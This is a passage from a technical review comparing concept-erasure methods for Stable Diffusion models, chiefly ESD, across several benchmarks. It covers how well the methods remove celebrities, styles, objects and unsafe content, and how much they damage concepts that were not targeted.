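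Other methods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. With long descriptions, UCE left the object in 26% of images and MACE in 30%. Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE did best on such prompts, but in their own results ESD did worse than both UCE and MACE on short and long descriptions.

The test is less informative for celebrities, because even the unedited model generated the right person from a long description in only 7.5% of images. For unsafe content, ESD cut the rate of unsafe images from 53% to 20% when the prompt named the category, but only from 39% to 29% with long descriptions. That was still the best result with long descriptions among the methods tested.

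ESD also damaged concepts it wasn't meant to erase. The model's accuracy in drawing other objects fell from 94% to 88% for randomly chosen objects and to 75% for objects similar to the erased one. Recognition of other styles fell much further, from about 68% to 31% for random styles and 20% for similar ones, whereas with MACE it fell only to 62% and 58%.

FID, by contrast, improved from 130 to 84 on the celebrity test prompts after ESD, the best score of any method. The reference images were everyday COCO photographs, so a model can improve its score just by no longer drawing the celebrity, as it can with nudity.

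Wei and colleagues also measured whether images of "a person" became more like images of men after ESD. The difference in CLIP similarity between male and female prompts rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the domain. The corresponding gap between White and Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the gap for Asian people stayed the same or fell. These CLIP figures don't support their conclusion that ESD also amplifies ethnic bias.

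### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists, ten cartoon or game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept. These prompts are longer and more like real requests than "a photo of Pikachu". The table gives ESD's averages over the four categories and its rank among the seven methods. Moon and colleagues don't specify which layers they trained for the ESD baseline.

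| Measure | Unedited | ESD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images showing the erased concept | 64.9% | 14.3% | 2 |
| The same, with translated prompts | 48.9% | 6.9% | 2 |
| FID on everyday captions | 13.2 | 14.5 | 3 |
| Aesthetic score on prompts for the concept | 5.34 | 5.27 | 5 |
| ImageReward on everyday captions | 0.17 | −0.08 | 5 |
| Other things in the prompt that appear | 56.4% | 54.8% | 5 |
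| Closely related words drawn correctly | 59.2% | 26.0% | 6 |

ImageReward estimates how well people would say an image fits its prompt. FID hardly changed for ESD models, but their ImageReward scores fell, which shows that they follow ordinary captions less closely.

Removal worked well for specific concepts, with the erased concept appearing in 5% of images for characters, 9% for celebrities and 10% for styles. The character and style figures are probably a little low, because the vision-language model that judged the images missed about one in six positive examples in a separate check. Unsafe content was much harder to remove, falling only from 65% to 34%. ESD also worked on prompts translated into five other European languages, so the edit doesn't depend on one exact English phrasing.

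The damage to other concepts is clearest in the last row. For each erased concept, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP's embedding space and generated ten images of each. ESD cut the success rate by more than half. After it erased Pikachu, the model drew a recognisable banana in 20% of images instead of 80%, and a lemon in 30% instead of 90%. Erasing Mickey Mouse completely removed Minnie Mouse and also removed kings. Erasing unsafe content left the model unable to draw a baby, a doll or a machine. The results for individual words are imprecise because each is based on only ten images, but the averages are based on many thousands.

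These results suggest that ESD does more than block a name. The edit also affects many words with similar embeddings, some of them quite unrelated in meaning, yet it often fails to block a plain description of the concept. If the benchmark used ESD-x, the dot-product rule for cross-attention would predict roughly this pattern.

Some of the damage may be avoidable while keeping ESD's loss. Receler trains a small added network with that loss and a mask-based penalty meant to confine the edit to the concept. It left the concept in 8.6% of images and kept 31.6% of related words, both better than ESD. But it was the worst of the seven methods at drawing the other things in a prompt, at 49.7%.

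Moon and colleagues also average each method's ranks over nine measures. ESD comes fifth with an average rank of 4.0, while UCE comes first with 2.8 despite ranking sixth for concept removal. The average weights computing time and concept removal equally, so it is a poor guide for anyone who mainly needs the concept gone.

### SDD under the same protocol

In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ESD and SDD on thousands of prompts for nudity and for other harmful content, such as violence. They also reported results for the prompts that had produced unsafe images from the unedited model in at least four of five attempts.

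Their table labels the results as the percentage of unsafe images removed. This can't be right, because ESD would then have removed only 16% of nudity, whereas the discussion says it did well on everything except harmful content. The figures make sense as the percentage remaining. On that reading:

| Prompts | ESD (% remaining) | SDD (% remaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, all | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Nudity, most effective | 16.0 | 4.2 |
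| Other harmful content, all | 63.6 | 24.8 |
| Other harmful content, most effective | 67.3 | 27.8 |

SDD therefore removed more in every row, and much more for harmful content. This result, from a much broader set of prompts, supports Kim and colleagues' own comparison. Ren and colleagues suggest that general concepts are hard for methods such as ESD because a short list of words can't cover every way a prompt can lead to harm, but this doesn't explain why SDD did so much better.

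They also found that erasing a concept can remove other things named in the same prompt. In one example, they used SDD to erase Iron Man and then prompted the model for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. Both Iron Man and the fireworks disappeared. SDD's loss makes this failure possible because it has no term for the other words in a longer prompt.

Ren and colleagues measured the effect by deleting the erased concept from each prompt and calculating the CLIP score between the remaining text and the image. For every method they plotted, these scores were lower than those for harmless prompts. The loss may be small for ESD, though. In the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, the other things in a prompt appeared almost as often after erasure as before.

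### A hundred erasures in a row

Requests to remove a person or an artist's style arrive over time, so a developer may have to edit a model that has already been edited. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tested this by erasing 100 concepts one after another with ESD-x and other methods, then checking 100 other concepts of the same kind. The table shows recognition rates before and after all 100 ESD-x edits. "Instances" are objects and characters.

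| Stable Diffusion version | Erased celebrities (%) | Other celebrities (%) | Erased instances (%) | Other instances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 88.0 → 23.0 | 70.6 → 12.9 | 80.2 → 28.9 | 78.6 → 27.7 |
| 1.5 | 88.8 → 79.2 | 70.6 → 58.2 | 79.9 → 58.6 | 78.9 → 58.0 |
| 2.1 | 88.8 → 62.0 | 75.6 → 41.8 | 74.3 → 69.2 | 70.2 → 64.4 |

ESD was no longer selective. In all three versions, celebrities who weren't erased lost a larger share of their original recognition rate than those who were. Instances lost about the same share whether or not they were targets. On version 1.4, the CLIP score for styles also fell about as much for erased artists (from 28.3 to 20.0) as for others (from 28.2 to 20.1). The celebrity edits also lowered the CLIP score for everyday captions from 26.5 to 22.0.

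The paper explains how such damage can build up. Suppose edit i changes the value that cross-attention computes for some unrelated prompt by a vector d_i. After N edits, the squared length of the total change is

‖Σ d_i‖² = Σ ‖d_i‖² + Σ_{i≠j} d_i · d_j

A hundred side effects of length 1 add up to a total of length 10 if they point in unrelated directions, and to 100 if they all point the same way. Edits that erase celebrities probably overlap, because each pushes away from much the same features of a famous face. The paper derives its analysis for edits computed with a formula, and ESD-x also changes other matrices, so the sum covers only part of what happens in ESD.

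Sequential erasure can avoid this failure. The paper's method, CEASE, uses a formula and keeps new edits from overlapping with old ones. On version 1.4, it left 3.5% of the erased celebrities and 65.9% of the others recognisable, while UCE left none recognisable in either group.

The difference between versions 1.4 and 1.5 is harder to explain. ESD left 23% of erased celebrities recognisable on one and 79% on the other, although the two models have the same architecture and text encoder and most other methods gave similar results on both. This suggests a difference between the training runs more than between the models, so the exact figures for ESD are unreliable. The evidence that ESD lacks selectivity is stronger because the problem appears in all three versions.

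Scores on COCO captions probably understate the effect on users. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that erasing 50 celebrities together with ESD-x lowered the CLIP score by 1.5 points on COCO captions but by 3.2 points on 10,000 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. With 100 artists erased, the drops were 1.5 and 4.1 points. Real prompts often name artists and famous people, which COCO captions seldom do.

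### Why the results disagree

Even the simplest measurement, how often an erased object still appears when the prompt names it, varies widely between studies.

| Study | Variant | Erased object recognised (%) | Other concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | ESD-u | 13 | 63 |
| *MACE* | ESD-u | 18 | 87 |
| *MACE* | ESD-x | 27 | 97 |
| Wei and colleagues | probably ESD-x | 10 | 88 |
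| Lu and colleagues | ESD-u | 1 | 70 |
| Lu and colleagues | ESD-x | 4 | 71 |

George and colleagues' comparison with TILDE was less favourable again, with about a quarter of erased objects remaining for both variants.

The choice of layers explains only part of this spread, since ESD-u alone ranges from 1% to 18%. The choice of objects can't explain Lu and colleagues' low figures either, because nine of their ten objects are also in Imagenette, which Gandikota and colleagues used. In the original experiment, ESD-u left churches recognisable in 54% of images. If each concept counts equally, Lu and colleagues' average of 1.0% over 13 concepts puts their figure for churches at no more than about 13%. The training, prompts or classification must have differed. Heavier training alone would probably have damaged other concepts more, but Lu and colleagues' figure for other concepts is no worse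 than the original one.

Classifiers probably contribute. If CLIP has to assign each image to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it will sometimes assign the erased class to an image that shows none of them. A classifier with 1,000 labels has many more incorrect labels it could assign instead. This could inflate the remaining share in *MACE*, but it wouldn't obviously favour one erasure method over another. Yet the rankings of ESD and UCE on objects also reverse. UCE left fewer erased objects than ESD-x in the MACE comparison (14% against 27%), while ESD left fewer than UCE in the tests by Wei and colleagues (10% against 17%). The most likely reasons are different object classes or training settings, but the published results don't separate their effects.

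The ranking of methods sometimes depends only on how a paper combines its measurements. *MACE* gives each method one overall score, the harmonic mean of three percentages that measure removal of the name, removal of its synonyms, and preservation of other classes. ESD-u scores 83.7 and ESD-x 76.9, although ESD-x preserves other classes better by ten points. Removal counts twice in this score. Recalculating it from the published averages without the synonyms gives nearly equal scores of 84.2 for ESD-u and 83.5 for ESD-x.
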